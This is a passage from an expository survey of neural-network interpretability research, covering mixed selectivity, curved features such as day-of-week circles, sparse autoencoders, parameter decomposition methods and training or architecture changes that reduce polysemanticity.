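The input codes of Network A allow another reply, about the choice of parts. The codes for fur, paws and legs each switch on four input units, and the code for fleas switches on six. The codes for scales, fins and gills switch on only two each, and the code for eggs three. Let n be the number of units a property's code switches on, and let F be 1 for fish and 0 for dogs and cats. The third input unit is on only for fish, so it gives F directly. A single rule then covers all seventeen propositions: each is true if 4F + n lies between 3.5 and 7.5, and false otherwise.

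| Proposition | F | n | 4F + n | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 0 | 4 | 4 | True |
| Cats have gills | 0 | 2 | 2 | False |
| Fish have fins | 1 | 2 | 6 | True |
| Fish have eggs | 1 | 3 | 7 | True |
| Fish have legs | 1 | 4 | 8 | False |

Two hidden units are enough to apply the rule. One switches on above 3.5 and the other above 7.5, and the output is "true" if only the first is on. The rule also gives the right answers for "Cats have legs" (4) and "Cats have scales" (2).

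A network built this way has no part for "Dogs have fur", so Ramsey and colleagues would be right that nobody can ask whether that proposition helped to produce an answer. But the network is completely readable, and its parts are easy to test. For example, changing F from 0 to 1 for "Dogs have fur" raises the sum to 8 and changes the answer to "false". It is unknown whether training led Network A to this rule, which works only because of how the input codes happened to turn out. Still, the example shows that a network can lack a separate record for each fact and consist of other kinds of parts.

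Researchers also have to measure how distributed each network is. LibreTexts describes an experiment by Medler, Dawson and Kingstone, who trained a network on a logic problem, interpreted its 16 hidden units and then removed them one at a time. Removing units with more local functions caused more severe and specific damage. Some units in this ordinary trained network had fairly separate functions that nobody had assigned.

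### Mixed responses in the brain

Neuroscientists faced the same question with real neurons. Many cells in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and memory, respond to combinations of things with no obvious theme. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analyzed recordings from monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. They argued that these mixed responses are useful because they expand what later neurons can compute.

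A made-up task shows why. An animal must press a lever for a cup under one rule, and for anything except a cup under another. Let s be 1 if the object is a cup and 0 if not, and let c be 1 if the second rule applies and 0 if the first does. The animal should press if exactly one of the two is 1. Suppose one neuron represents c, another represents s, and a later neuron triggers a press if uc + vs is above a threshold t. Pressing when only c is 1 requires u > t, and pressing when only s is 1 requires v > t. Not pressing when both are 0 requires t ≥ 0. Then u + v > 2t ≥ t, so any weights u and v that get these three cases right make the animal wrongly press when both are 1.

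With a third neuron, m, that is active only when c and s are both 1, the sum c + s − 2m is 1 when the animal should press and 0 otherwise. There are 16 ways to assign "press" or "don't press" to the four situations. A readout of the two pure neurons can produce 14 of them, and adding the mixed neuron lets it produce all 16. The mixing has to be nonlinear. A neuron that represents c + s would not help, because the readout can already compute that sum from the pure neurons.

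Rigotti and colleagues found this kind of nonlinear mixing in the recordings. They also measured the dimensionality of the neural activity, which limits how many such assignments a simple readout can produce. This dimensionality collapsed when the monkeys made mistakes. That links the mixing to performance, but the correlation doesn't show that the loss of dimensions caused the mistakes.

These results are a strong reason not to expect one meaning per neuron, but a weaker reason to give up on separate variables, because Rigotti and colleagues could still decode each aspect of the task from the population, even after they had removed individual cells' selectivity for it. A code may be easy to summarize by its variables but very long to describe cell by cell if its neurons respond to many combinations of those variables. Ten yes-or-no variables, for example, have 1,024 combinations.

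When several objects are in view, a neuron's response is often roughly a weighted average of its responses to each object alone. In *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, Orhan and Ma (2015) showed that some forms of this mixing severely reduce how accurately anyone can recover the individual objects, often by more than a large increase in noise would.

Two neurons are enough to illustrate this. Let the first respond with ws₁ + (1 − w)s₂ and the second with (1 − w)s₁ + ws₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the two objects' values, and let both neurons have independent noise of size 1. To recover s₁, multiply the first response by w/(2w − 1), multiply the second by (1 − w)/(2w − 1), and subtract. This also amplifies the noise:

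| w | Multipliers | Noise in the recovered value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 and 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | none exist | recovery is impossible |

Whether a mixed code has recoverable parts depends on how much the mixing proportions vary across neurons, which can be measured. The parts can be recovered if the proportions vary enough, but not if every neuron mixes the objects in the same proportions. Orhan and Ma likewise found that mixing does less harm when it varies across neurons.

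### Features that are shapes

The newest form of the objection is that networks have parts, but not every part is a direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, proposed a test for whether a feature needs several dimensions. A two-dimensional feature is reducible if one can choose axes along which it splits into two features that are statistically independent, or that never occur together. The position of a randomly placed point on a square map is reducible because its longitude and latitude are independent. The position of a point on the unit circle is not reducible. Its coordinates satisfy x² + y² = 1, so knowing x determines y except for its sign, and rotating the axes does not remove this dependence.

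To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions and looked at the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, some groups formed circles, with the days of the week or the months of the year in order. A circle is convenient for calendar arithmetic. If Monday is at 0 degrees and each day adds 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, then Friday is at about 205.7 degrees. Adding four more days gives about 411.4 degrees, which is the same position as 51.4, or Tuesday.

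A circle in a plot could still be a by-product that the model never uses. So the researchers asked two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. While the models were answering, the researchers moved the activations to another day's position on the circle. This shifted the answers toward those that fit the new day, so the models use the circle for this task. The interventions provide less evidence about whether they use it whenever a text mentions a day.

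Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a more elaborate curve. In text with lines of fixed width, a language model has to predict when a line will end, although it receives only tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break. If lines had up to 150 characters and the count lay along one straight direction, neighboring counts would differ by less than 1% of the range and would be easy to confuse. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. Haiku represents the count as a position on a curve that winds through a handful of dimensions, so nearby counts are similar but distinguishable.

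The model also computes with the curve. Attention heads rotate it to compare the current character count with the line's width, which gives the number of characters left. The model represents that number and the length of the next word along roughly perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. If six characters are left and the next word has eight letters, the model should predict a line break. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this account by intervening on the model, and they also found strings of characters that disrupt the count.

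### How a sparse autoencoder covers a curve

A sparse autoencoder describes a circle badly because of its loss. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every point on a circle exactly, with at most two active at a time. For a point at 45 degrees, both active latents have the value 0.71, so the sparsity penalty is proportional to 1.41. A fifth latent pointing straight at that position would need a value of only 1. Adding latents around the circle therefore lowers the penalty, as long as the dictionary has room for them.

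If only one latent may be active at a time, the number of latents determines the accuracy. With n equally spaced directions, a point is at most 180/n degrees from the nearest one, and the reconstruction misses on average 18% of the point's squared length with four latents, 2.3% with twelve and 0.8% with twenty. Adding latents improves the reconstruction but lengthens the description. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) examined five kinds of sparse autoencoder and found that they cover curved features with many latents in this way. Gurnee and colleagues saw the same in Haiku, where each latent in a family was active for a limited range of character counts.

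Such latents can pass the usual tests of interpretability. "About 40 characters into the line" is a clear label, and it would accurately predict when the latent is active. But the labels leave out the order of the latents and the fact that the model rotates the whole curve at once. Someone who has only the labels would have to explain the rotation as a large table of connections between latents. The dictionary does preserve some of the order, because neighboring latents have similar directions (with twenty latents on a circle, neighbors have a cosine similarity of 0.95). This similarity is why Engels and colleagues could find circles by grouping latents.

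### One shape or several directions

One-dimensional features can also account for the same circle. Seven features, one for each day, can point in evenly spaced directions in a plane, and because usually only one is active, they produce the same seven points. Correlations between such features can also produce a circle, as they do for the months in Prieto and colleagues' word network.

The two descriptions can't be told apart from a plot of the points, but they make different predictions. If the network uses an angle, a position halfway between Monday and Tuesday should mean something in between, and later layers should treat "two days later" as the same rotation from any starting day. If the network uses seven separate features, a halfway position should act like a weak Monday plus a weak Tuesday, and each sum of a day and an interval needs its own connection. The rotation in Haiku and the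 calendar experiments favor the angle for those tasks, while the network of Prieto and colleagues clearly uses separate features. A model could also use both, with an angle for arithmetic and separate features for recalling that the Sabbath falls on a Saturday.

The feature can still be read even where the shape is the better description. Two linear readings give x and y, the arctangent turns them into an angle, and dividing by 51.4 degrees gives the day. This readout is nonlinear, but it is short and the same for every input. It works only if the feature has the plane to itself, or nearly so. If a day and a month were both points on a circle of the same size in the same plane, a day at 0 degrees and a month at 90 would add up to the same vector as a day at 90 and a month at 0.

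The readout also requires knowing that the feature is a circle. People already knew that days and months repeat and that characters in a line can be counted, so Engels, Gurnee and their colleagues could recognize what they had found. For a concept without a name, a researcher would have to discover the shape and its meaning together. Part of what sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct may also not be sparse enough for either description.

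## The view that the readable parts lie in the weights

A dictionary of latents can describe the curve that represents character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, both before and after the model rotates it, but the weights perform the rotation. Some researchers therefore look for a network's readable parts in its weights. In an introduction to one such method, Goodfire argues that reading activations does not explain the computations that produced them.

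The obvious difficulty is that unrelated pieces of knowledge share weights, so learning one can damage another.

### Forgetting and side effects

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) demonstrated the damage in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*. They trained a network on addition problems that included the number one, such as 4 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it only on problems that included the number two. The network learned the new sums but quickly lost most of the old ones.

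The memory of four weights shows how this happens. Suppose it already stores items a, b and c and has to learn the fourth item, the pattern (1, 1, 1, −1) with the output 2. It currently outputs 1 for this pattern, and the smallest correction is to add (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25) to the weights. But this also shifts the outputs for the old items from 3, 1 and −2 to 3.5, 1.5 and −1.5. The memory can store all four items exactly, but training on the new item alone does not produce the weights that do so.

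Editing a finished model raises the same problem. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model complete every emoticon as a surprised face by predicting "o" after the colon. The model's predictions after colons with other uses had to stay the same. The researchers trained small corrections to one weight matrix and penalized changes to any other prediction. Even so, they faced a trade-off between making "o" more likely and leaving other predictions unchanged.

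The mechanisms behind different behaviors may still be separable. Someone who knows how much each item contributes to each of the four weights can remove one item without changing the others. Researchers use parameter decomposition to try to find such contributions in a trained network.

### Dividing a weight among components

Take a layer with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two outputs. The first output is 3x₁ + x₂ and the second is 2x₂, so the layer has four weights: 3, 1, 0 and 2. They can be the sum of two components:

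| Weight | Component A | Component B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From x₁ to the first output | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| From x₂ to the first output | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| From x₁ to the second output | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| From x₂ to the second output | 1 | 1 | 2 |

On the input (1, 1), the layer outputs (4, 2), all of it from component A. On the input (1, −1), it outputs (2, −2), all of it from component B. If the layer only receives multiples of these two inputs, one component is enough to compute each output, even though both contribute to every weight.

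Other ways of dividing the layer also add up to the layer's weights. One could put the two weights of the first output in one component and those of the second output in another, which means reading the layer unit by unit. But both components would then be needed for both inputs. The best division also depends on the data. If the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1), it would be better to separate the weights that lead out of x₁ from those that lead out of x₂.

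Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three conditions for a good decomposition:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's original weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few components as possible on any one input.
- Simplicity: each component involves as little computational machinery as possible.

Each condition rules out a useless answer. Without simplicity, the whole network could count as a single component, which would be faithful and minimal. Without minimality, each weight could be listed as its own component. Without faithfulness, one could invent a separate component for each input that happens to give the right output, creating a lookup table with no connection to the network.

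Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve many neurons in several layers but could still correspond to a single vector in the space of all the weights. Removing that vector should change the output when the network uses the fact and have no effect otherwise. Ramsey, Stich and Garon could not find such a part in Network A, but a component can be separate even if it shares all its weights with other components.

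### The first method

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues introduced, starts with a fixed number of components, each as large as the whole network. Training adjusts them to reduce three losses, one for each condition.

The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. For minimality, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on a given input. It then runs the network with only the most important components and measures how far the result is from the original output.

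The simplicity loss favors matrices of low rank. A rank-one matrix reads from one direction in the activations and writes to one direction. In the example, A reads x₁ + x₂ and writes a multiple of (2, 1), while B reads x₁ − x₂ and writes a multiple of (1, −1). A matrix of higher rank is a sum of several such maps, and its singular values measure their strengths. To compute the loss, APD raises each singular value to a power between 0 and 1 and adds the results. With a power of 0.5, one singular value of 1 gives a loss of 1, while two values of 0.5 give 1.41, so the loss is lower when a component is concentrated in one map.

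The researchers tested APD on three small networks whose mechanisms they knew. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, APD found one component for each feature, matching that feature's column in the weight matrix. The second network was trained to compute more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and the third had a similar task spread over two layers. In both, APD found components for the individual functions, including some that crossed layers. The errors were small, but the researchers reported that the results took a lot of tuning and that some components still mixed mechanisms, which they suspected came from keeping a fixed number of components at each step (Apollo Research, 2025).

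APD was also expensive, since a thousand components require a thousand times the memory of the original network.

### Testing combinations of removals

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD, 2025) used smaller pieces, called subcomponents, each of which is a rank-one part of a single weight matrix. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one piece of it can be described with 3,840 numbers. Subcomponents that work together can later form a larger component.

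SPD also replaced the gradient estimates. A second network learns to predict the causal importance g of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 (unnecessary) to 1 (indispensable). The method then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, it can be present to any degree, and the network should still produce its original output.

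SPD's test is stricter than removing all the unnecessary subcomponents at once. Suppose two subcomponents add 5 and −5 to the same output. They might seem unnecessary because removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the output by 5, so both count as important.

The test also guards against the kind of splitting in which a sparse autoencoder covers a circle with more and more latents. Suppose a layer passes on a two-dimensional vector unchanged. Four rank-one pieces, at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, could each handle inputs in their own direction, so that only one would seem necessary at a time. Together the four pieces double every vector, so a fifth must subtract the surplus for the pieces to add up to the layer's weights. On an input at 45 degrees, the matching piece alone gives the right output, and so do all five together, but the first four without the fifth give an output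 twice as large as it should be. A forum discussion of *Attribution-based parameter decomposition* reaches the same conclusion from faithfulness alone, that a linear map in d dimensions should appear as one d-dimensional component, however many components the method allows.

According to Bushnaq and colleagues, SPD identified known mechanisms in toy models, and another team used it to find induction heads in a toy transformer. Induction heads are attention heads that help continue a sequence the way it continued earlier in the text. When Bushnaq and colleagues tried SPD on language models, they found several problems they had missed. One was that random removals rarely include the most damaging combinations, so a decomposition could pass the test on average but fail badly on some of those combinations.

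### A decomposed language model

The next method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), adds a program that searches for the most damaging removals, and trains the subcomponents to withstand them. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They decomposed the 28 million parameters in its attention and MLP layers, but not the matrix that represents the vocabulary.

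The researchers allowed 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 remained live, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. On average, the model needed 205 of them per token. The model has 12,288 MLP neurons, more than the number of live subcomponents, which is relevant to whether it computes more features than it has neurons. The comparison is loose because the 9,972 include subcomponents of the attention layers, and each MLP layer has two matrices that the method decomposes separately. According to the published counts, the second layer's MLP has 462 live subcomponents and 3,072 neurons. The total also depends on the threshold. When the researchers instead counted subcomponents active at least once per million tokens, they found 6,500 to 7,000.

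This second count barely changed when they varied the allowed number of subcomponents from half to four times the original, whereas the number of live transcoder latents grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. VPD therefore seems to avoid splitting in practice as well as in theory, at least on this model.

One of the clearest mechanisms directs attention to the preceding words. An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions, and moves information from the positions that match best. In the second layer, VPD found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that the model needed on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. Their match is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Examining the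 heads one by one would have revealed several partial versions of this mechanism.

The researchers also traced how the model predicts "her" in "The princess lost her crown". It assigns the word a probability of 0.586. They searched for the fewest subcomponents that could produce the prediction and found six, in two pathways. One pathway carries information about the princess's gender to the next position, and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. With these six subcomponents alone, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

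The six subcomponents explain only part of the prediction. When the search program restored a badly chosen selection of the others, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six can produce "her" but cannot suppress the pathways that lead to other words. A search that took the worst selections into account kept 150 subcomponents, and with those the probability fell only to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits may have the same weakness, because most methods for finding them do not test the worst case. The larger circuit is harder to read, and the researchers did not try to explain all of it. One subcomponent in the female pathway also seems to be polysemantic, since it is active in scientific contexts.

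### How faithful the decomposition is

With all its subcomponents, the decomposed model had a loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. When the researchers kept only the subcomponents that the method marked as important on each token, the loss rose to 2.94. The original model had reached that loss after about 12% of its training, so the subcomponents that seem unnecessary on any one token still contribute a good deal.

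After 20 steps of the search for damaging removals, the model's outputs differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.83 (a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities). After 320 steps, the divergence was 40. Setting all the decomposed weights to zero gives about 67, so removing some combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts nearly destroys the model's predictions.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that a decomposition should not have to survive every possible removal. Suppose that 1,000 unused circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to an output at random. Their total is typically about 0.3 in either direction. If a program removes all the negative contributions, about 500 positive ones remain, which add up to about 5. The test makes this harder by applying the same removals to a whole batch of texts, so the program can't tailor them to the noise on a single input.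 The divergence was still 40, which suggests that random noise does not explain all of it. The researchers expect that better training could make the decomposition much more robust, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

Editing offers a more practical test. Several subcomponents in one MLP matrix were active almost only on the first characters of emoticons. The researchers edited the output of one so that it promoted "o". This edit disturbed nearby words more than a correction trained on ten examples did, but it disturbed the rest of the text less. A correction trained on 947 examples did better on both measures. The researchers had also picked a task for which the model had suitable subcomponents. The experiment shows that a person can make a planned change by editing a subcomponent, but it does not yet show that this causes fewer side effects than ordinary training.

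### Cost, simplicity and scale

VPD needs much less compute than APD, but it still needs a lot. The network that predicts causal importance is a transformer with eight layers, and its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly 19 times as many as the method decomposes. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model only for the kind of text that matters to an investigation. In a forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they describe the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". However, the model they decomposed is about 1/500 the size of the one Tigges and colleagues used to study neurons.

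It is also unclear how to measure simplicity. Rank can fail as a measure because two unrelated mechanisms that write in the same direction add up to a single rank-one matrix. If one reads x₁ + x₂ and the other reads x₁ − x₂, their sum reads 2x₁. If the two mechanisms are never used together, the network needs one component at a time whether or not they are merged, so minimality gives no reason to separate them. In some earlier decompositions, the researchers saw subcomponents that seemed to combine two unrelated functions in this way.

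VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a subcomponent is important. If that number is s, the penalty is proportional to s log₂(1 + s). This formula gives about 4,480 for a merged subcomponent that is important on 500 tokens, and a total of about 3,990 for two separate ones that are important on 250 tokens each. The researchers chose the formula largely because it worked, and they say they have no principled measure of how simple a computation is.

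A reader of the forum post raised the related concern that, if the method depends on each component being important on few tokens, it might miss the mechanisms that matter most for safety, such as one that supports deception throughout a conversation. An author replied that VPD had found the attention mechanism for preceding words, which is used on almost every token. The method would struggle if many circuits in one layer were all used on every token, but in theory it could separate circuits that are merely common, unless they were always used together.

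Even a perfect division of the weights would leave part of the computation unexplained, because the effects of several subcomponents combine in the neurons' nonlinearities, which lie between the matrices. The graphs that Bushnaq and colleagues drew for the princess prompt show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on that input, but not the rule that connects them.

### Whether the components are unique

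Faithfulness limits how many mechanisms a network can have. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* argues that superposition lets a network have more features than its activations have dimensions, but that the network cannot have more circuits than weights. If so, decomposing weights leaves less of the freedom that makes it hard to choose between dictionaries of activations. But this limit does not determine what the parts are, as the different ways of dividing the two-by-two layer show.

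Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD several times from different random starts and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained subcomponents. This measure is strict because two rank-one matrices are similar only if both their reading and writing directions are. Separately, those directions averaged 0.52 and 0.48. Transcoders trained in the usual way agreed more closely between runs, averaging 0.81 for the single-layer version and 0.61 for the cross-layer version. When the researchers trained transcoders to match the model's final output, as VPD does, the averages dropped to 0.44 and 0.35.

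The researchers are not sure that a single correct decomposition exists. Networks may learn well partly because many different weight settings solve the same problem, and there may also be many equally faithful ways to divide one network into parts. The researchers would like different runs to agree, but they care more that a decomposition is faithful to what the network computes.

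## The view that training and architecture cause the entanglement

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many different weight settings solve the same problem. If so, some of them may be much easier to read than others, and nothing in ordinary training favors those. Some researchers therefore attribute part of the entanglement to how people train and build networks, and try to prevent it instead of untangling a finished model. They can accept that a shortage of dimensions forces some features together and still argue that better training could stop others from sharing neurons.

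### Sharing by chance

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues describe one such reason, which they call incidental polysemanticity, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024). A neuron can acquire two unrelated features because of its random initial weights, even if plenty of other neurons are free. Their report *Incidental polysemanticity* demonstrates this in a toy model adapted from Elhage and colleagues, with at least as many neurons as features. Each training example has exactly one active feature, and the loss includes an L1 penalty on the neurons' activations, like the one on a sparse autoencoder's latents.

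Let wᵢ be the list of weights that connect feature i to the m neurons. Sharing comes about in four steps:

1. The weights in wᵢ start at small random values, and one neuron happens to have the largest.
2. Training tries to bring wᵢ to length 1, which makes each weight grow in proportion to its size. The penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount, λ. Leaving out a constant factor, a weight of size s changes at the rate (1 − |wᵢ|²)s − λ.
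3. Weights above λ/(1 − |wᵢ|²) grow, and the rest shrink. With |wᵢ|² = 0.9 and λ = 0.01, this threshold is 0.1. It rises as wᵢ approaches length 1, so neurons drop out until only one is left, most likely the one with the largest weight at the start.
4. Sometimes the same neuron wins two features. If both weights have the same sign, each feature causes a false reading of the other, and training pushes at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the false reading. Sharing then costs nothing, so it persists.

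In a network with n features and m neurons, two given features have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m, and their signs are opposite half the time. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so about n²/(4m) neurons should end up with two features. For 256 features, that is 64 neurons in a network of 256, and still 4 in a network of 4,096, which has sixteen neurons for every feature. The team trained networks across this range, and the counts matched the estimate fairly well. Getting the expected number below one would take more than 16,000 neurons, so widening a network is an inefficient way to prevent entanglement.

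A commenter on the report objected that the result depends on features never occurring together, since features with opposite signs cancel when both are active. The commenter predicted that neurons would largely stop sharing features if the features occurred together often enough in training. The team replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely do. They also acknowledged that few real networks use this penalty, so the formula can't predict how many neurons in a language model are polysemantic by chance. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative poles separately, and by that count each pole of the shared neurons in this model represents only one feature.

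Because this kind of sharing depends on how training unfolds, the team suggests correcting it during training. One could copy a shared neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and train for a few more steps. Each copy might then come to represent one of the features.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to produce "fractured entangled representations" when it optimizes a fixed objective. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if behaviors that should be independent affect each other.

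Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated them to produce the next generation. Users had no fixed target and could pick whatever looked interesting. Each picture came from its own small network, which takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the center and returns the pixel's color. Because these inputs depend only on the pixel's position, researchers can also draw any hidden neuron's complete behavior as a picture.

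Kumar and colleagues took an evolved network that draws a skull and rearranged it into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. Although the two skulls look identical, the networks' hidden neurons differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patchworks, and the two halves of the image match only at the output.

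A made-up example with a single input shows why this could matter. Two networks both output 2|x|, which is symmetrical around zero. The first computes |x| in one hidden unit and doubles it. The second computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) in separate hidden units, doubles each and adds them. If one outgoing weight is raised from 2 to 3, the first network outputs 3|x|, which is still symmetrical, while the second network's output has a steepness of 3 on one side of zero and 2 on the other.

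Kumar and colleagues did the same with the picture networks, changing one weight at a time over a range of values:

| Picture | Evolved network | Network trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Skull | One weight controls how far the mouth opens, and another makes an eye wink | Changes distort the skull and break its symmetry |
| Butterfly | Changes are recognizable and keep the wings symmetrical | Changes usually break the symmetry |
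| Apple | One weight swings the stem from side to side | A weight that changes the apple's size also changes its stem |

The researchers chose examples that showed each network at its best, but they published all the sweeps. They also considered whether the trained network was a rotated version of a tidy one. Its layers looked only slightly more orderly when described by their principal components. Changing weights along random directions, which does not favor any choice of axes, still distorted the trained network's skull and produced sensible variations of the evolved network's skull.

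The comparison is less informative about the cause. The two networks differ in the algorithm used, whether people who liked symmetry were involved, the order in which patterns appeared, and whether the network grew during the search. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same type of evolutionary algorithm, given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, produced more bloated networks than the originals. That result points to the fixed target as the cause more than to gradient descent. One skull is also very little data for learning that skulls are symmetrical, and the researchers accept that training on many skulls might produce an orderly network.

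For language models, the evidence is mostly behavioral. GPT-3 (2020) correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials but failed each time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, which could mean either that it had learned a single method of addition or that it had more separate ones. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which changes to a prompt that did not affect its meaning lowered GPT-5's performance at following instructions by 18.3%. Fractured mechanisms would probably cause such inconsistency, but it can have other causes.

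Kumar and colleagues also suggest that superposition and polysemantic neurons are probably consequences of fractured circuitry. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the toy model with two sparse features and one dimension, sharing the dimension gives the lowest error, so better training would lead to sharing. Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the skull study, are more careful and do not assume that polysemantic neurons indicate a bad representation.

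### The effect of wiring

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, tested whether different wiring could help gradient descent do better on the same pictures. They kept the connection pattern of an evolved network, randomized its other weights and trained it again. Some hidden neurons showed symmetrical, recognizable parts of the picture, but the result was fragile and never matched the evolved network.

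They also started from an ordinary trained network and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its neurons more orderly. Other pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not make the neurons more orderly, so the result depended on which connections remained. For each picture, the score was also highest at a particular number of layers and fell with fewer or more.

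The score is the share of nonzero weights that the researchers could alter slightly while a vision-language model still recognized the object. It measures order only roughly, because a weight that hardly affects the picture counts as much as one that controls the mouth. But the experiments show that gradient descent does not always produce the same degree of disorder, even for a single picture. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 models suggest the same for a much larger network.

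### An activation function that favors single neurons

Elhage and colleagues had tried to change the architecture of language models in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). They replaced the usual nonlinearity in the MLP layers with one they called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax turns a layer's values into positive fractions that add up to 1, and larger values get larger fractions. Multiplying the layer's values by these fractions favors features that lie along a single neuron. In a layer of four neurons, (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length, becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of its strength, while one on a single neuron loses about 5%.

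More neurons became interpretable, but the models performed well only with an extra normalization step after the SoLU. That step rescales the layer's activations, which can make patterns of small values large again. The researchers suspected that many features were still spread over several neurons as small activations, which the normalization then enlarged. Someone who looked only at the strong activations before the normalization would miss these features and might think they fully understood the layer.

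This is the clearest case of a method that may have moved entangled features into weak activations instead of separating them. One can test for this by setting the weak activations to zero, as Tigges and colleagues later did in an ordinary model. If important features are hidden there, the model's predictions should get much worse.

### Transformers made mostly of zeros

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations, and a concept can't easily spread over many neurons. The models also had a milder limit on activations, with about one in four nonzero.

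The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, or dense, models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model needed the circuit.

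The circuit for closing strings has just nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark the model predicts.

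A circuit for closing nested lists allowed a stronger test. The model has to predict two closing brackets for a list within a list and one for a simple list. It estimates the depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05. The researchers predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for simple ones, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, although nobody had traced their circuits.

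Some entanglement remains in these models. The string circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. Only some components have the same meaning throughout the training data. On harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several components that also do other things, though much less than in dense models.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models one at a time, far more than in dense models. In the memory of four weights, by contrast, every weight combined contributions from three items. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, which inflates the total. If 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, 99.9% of the weights count as interpretable even if nobody understands any of the others.

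### The price of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match leading systems. At a fixed model size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. However, the researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

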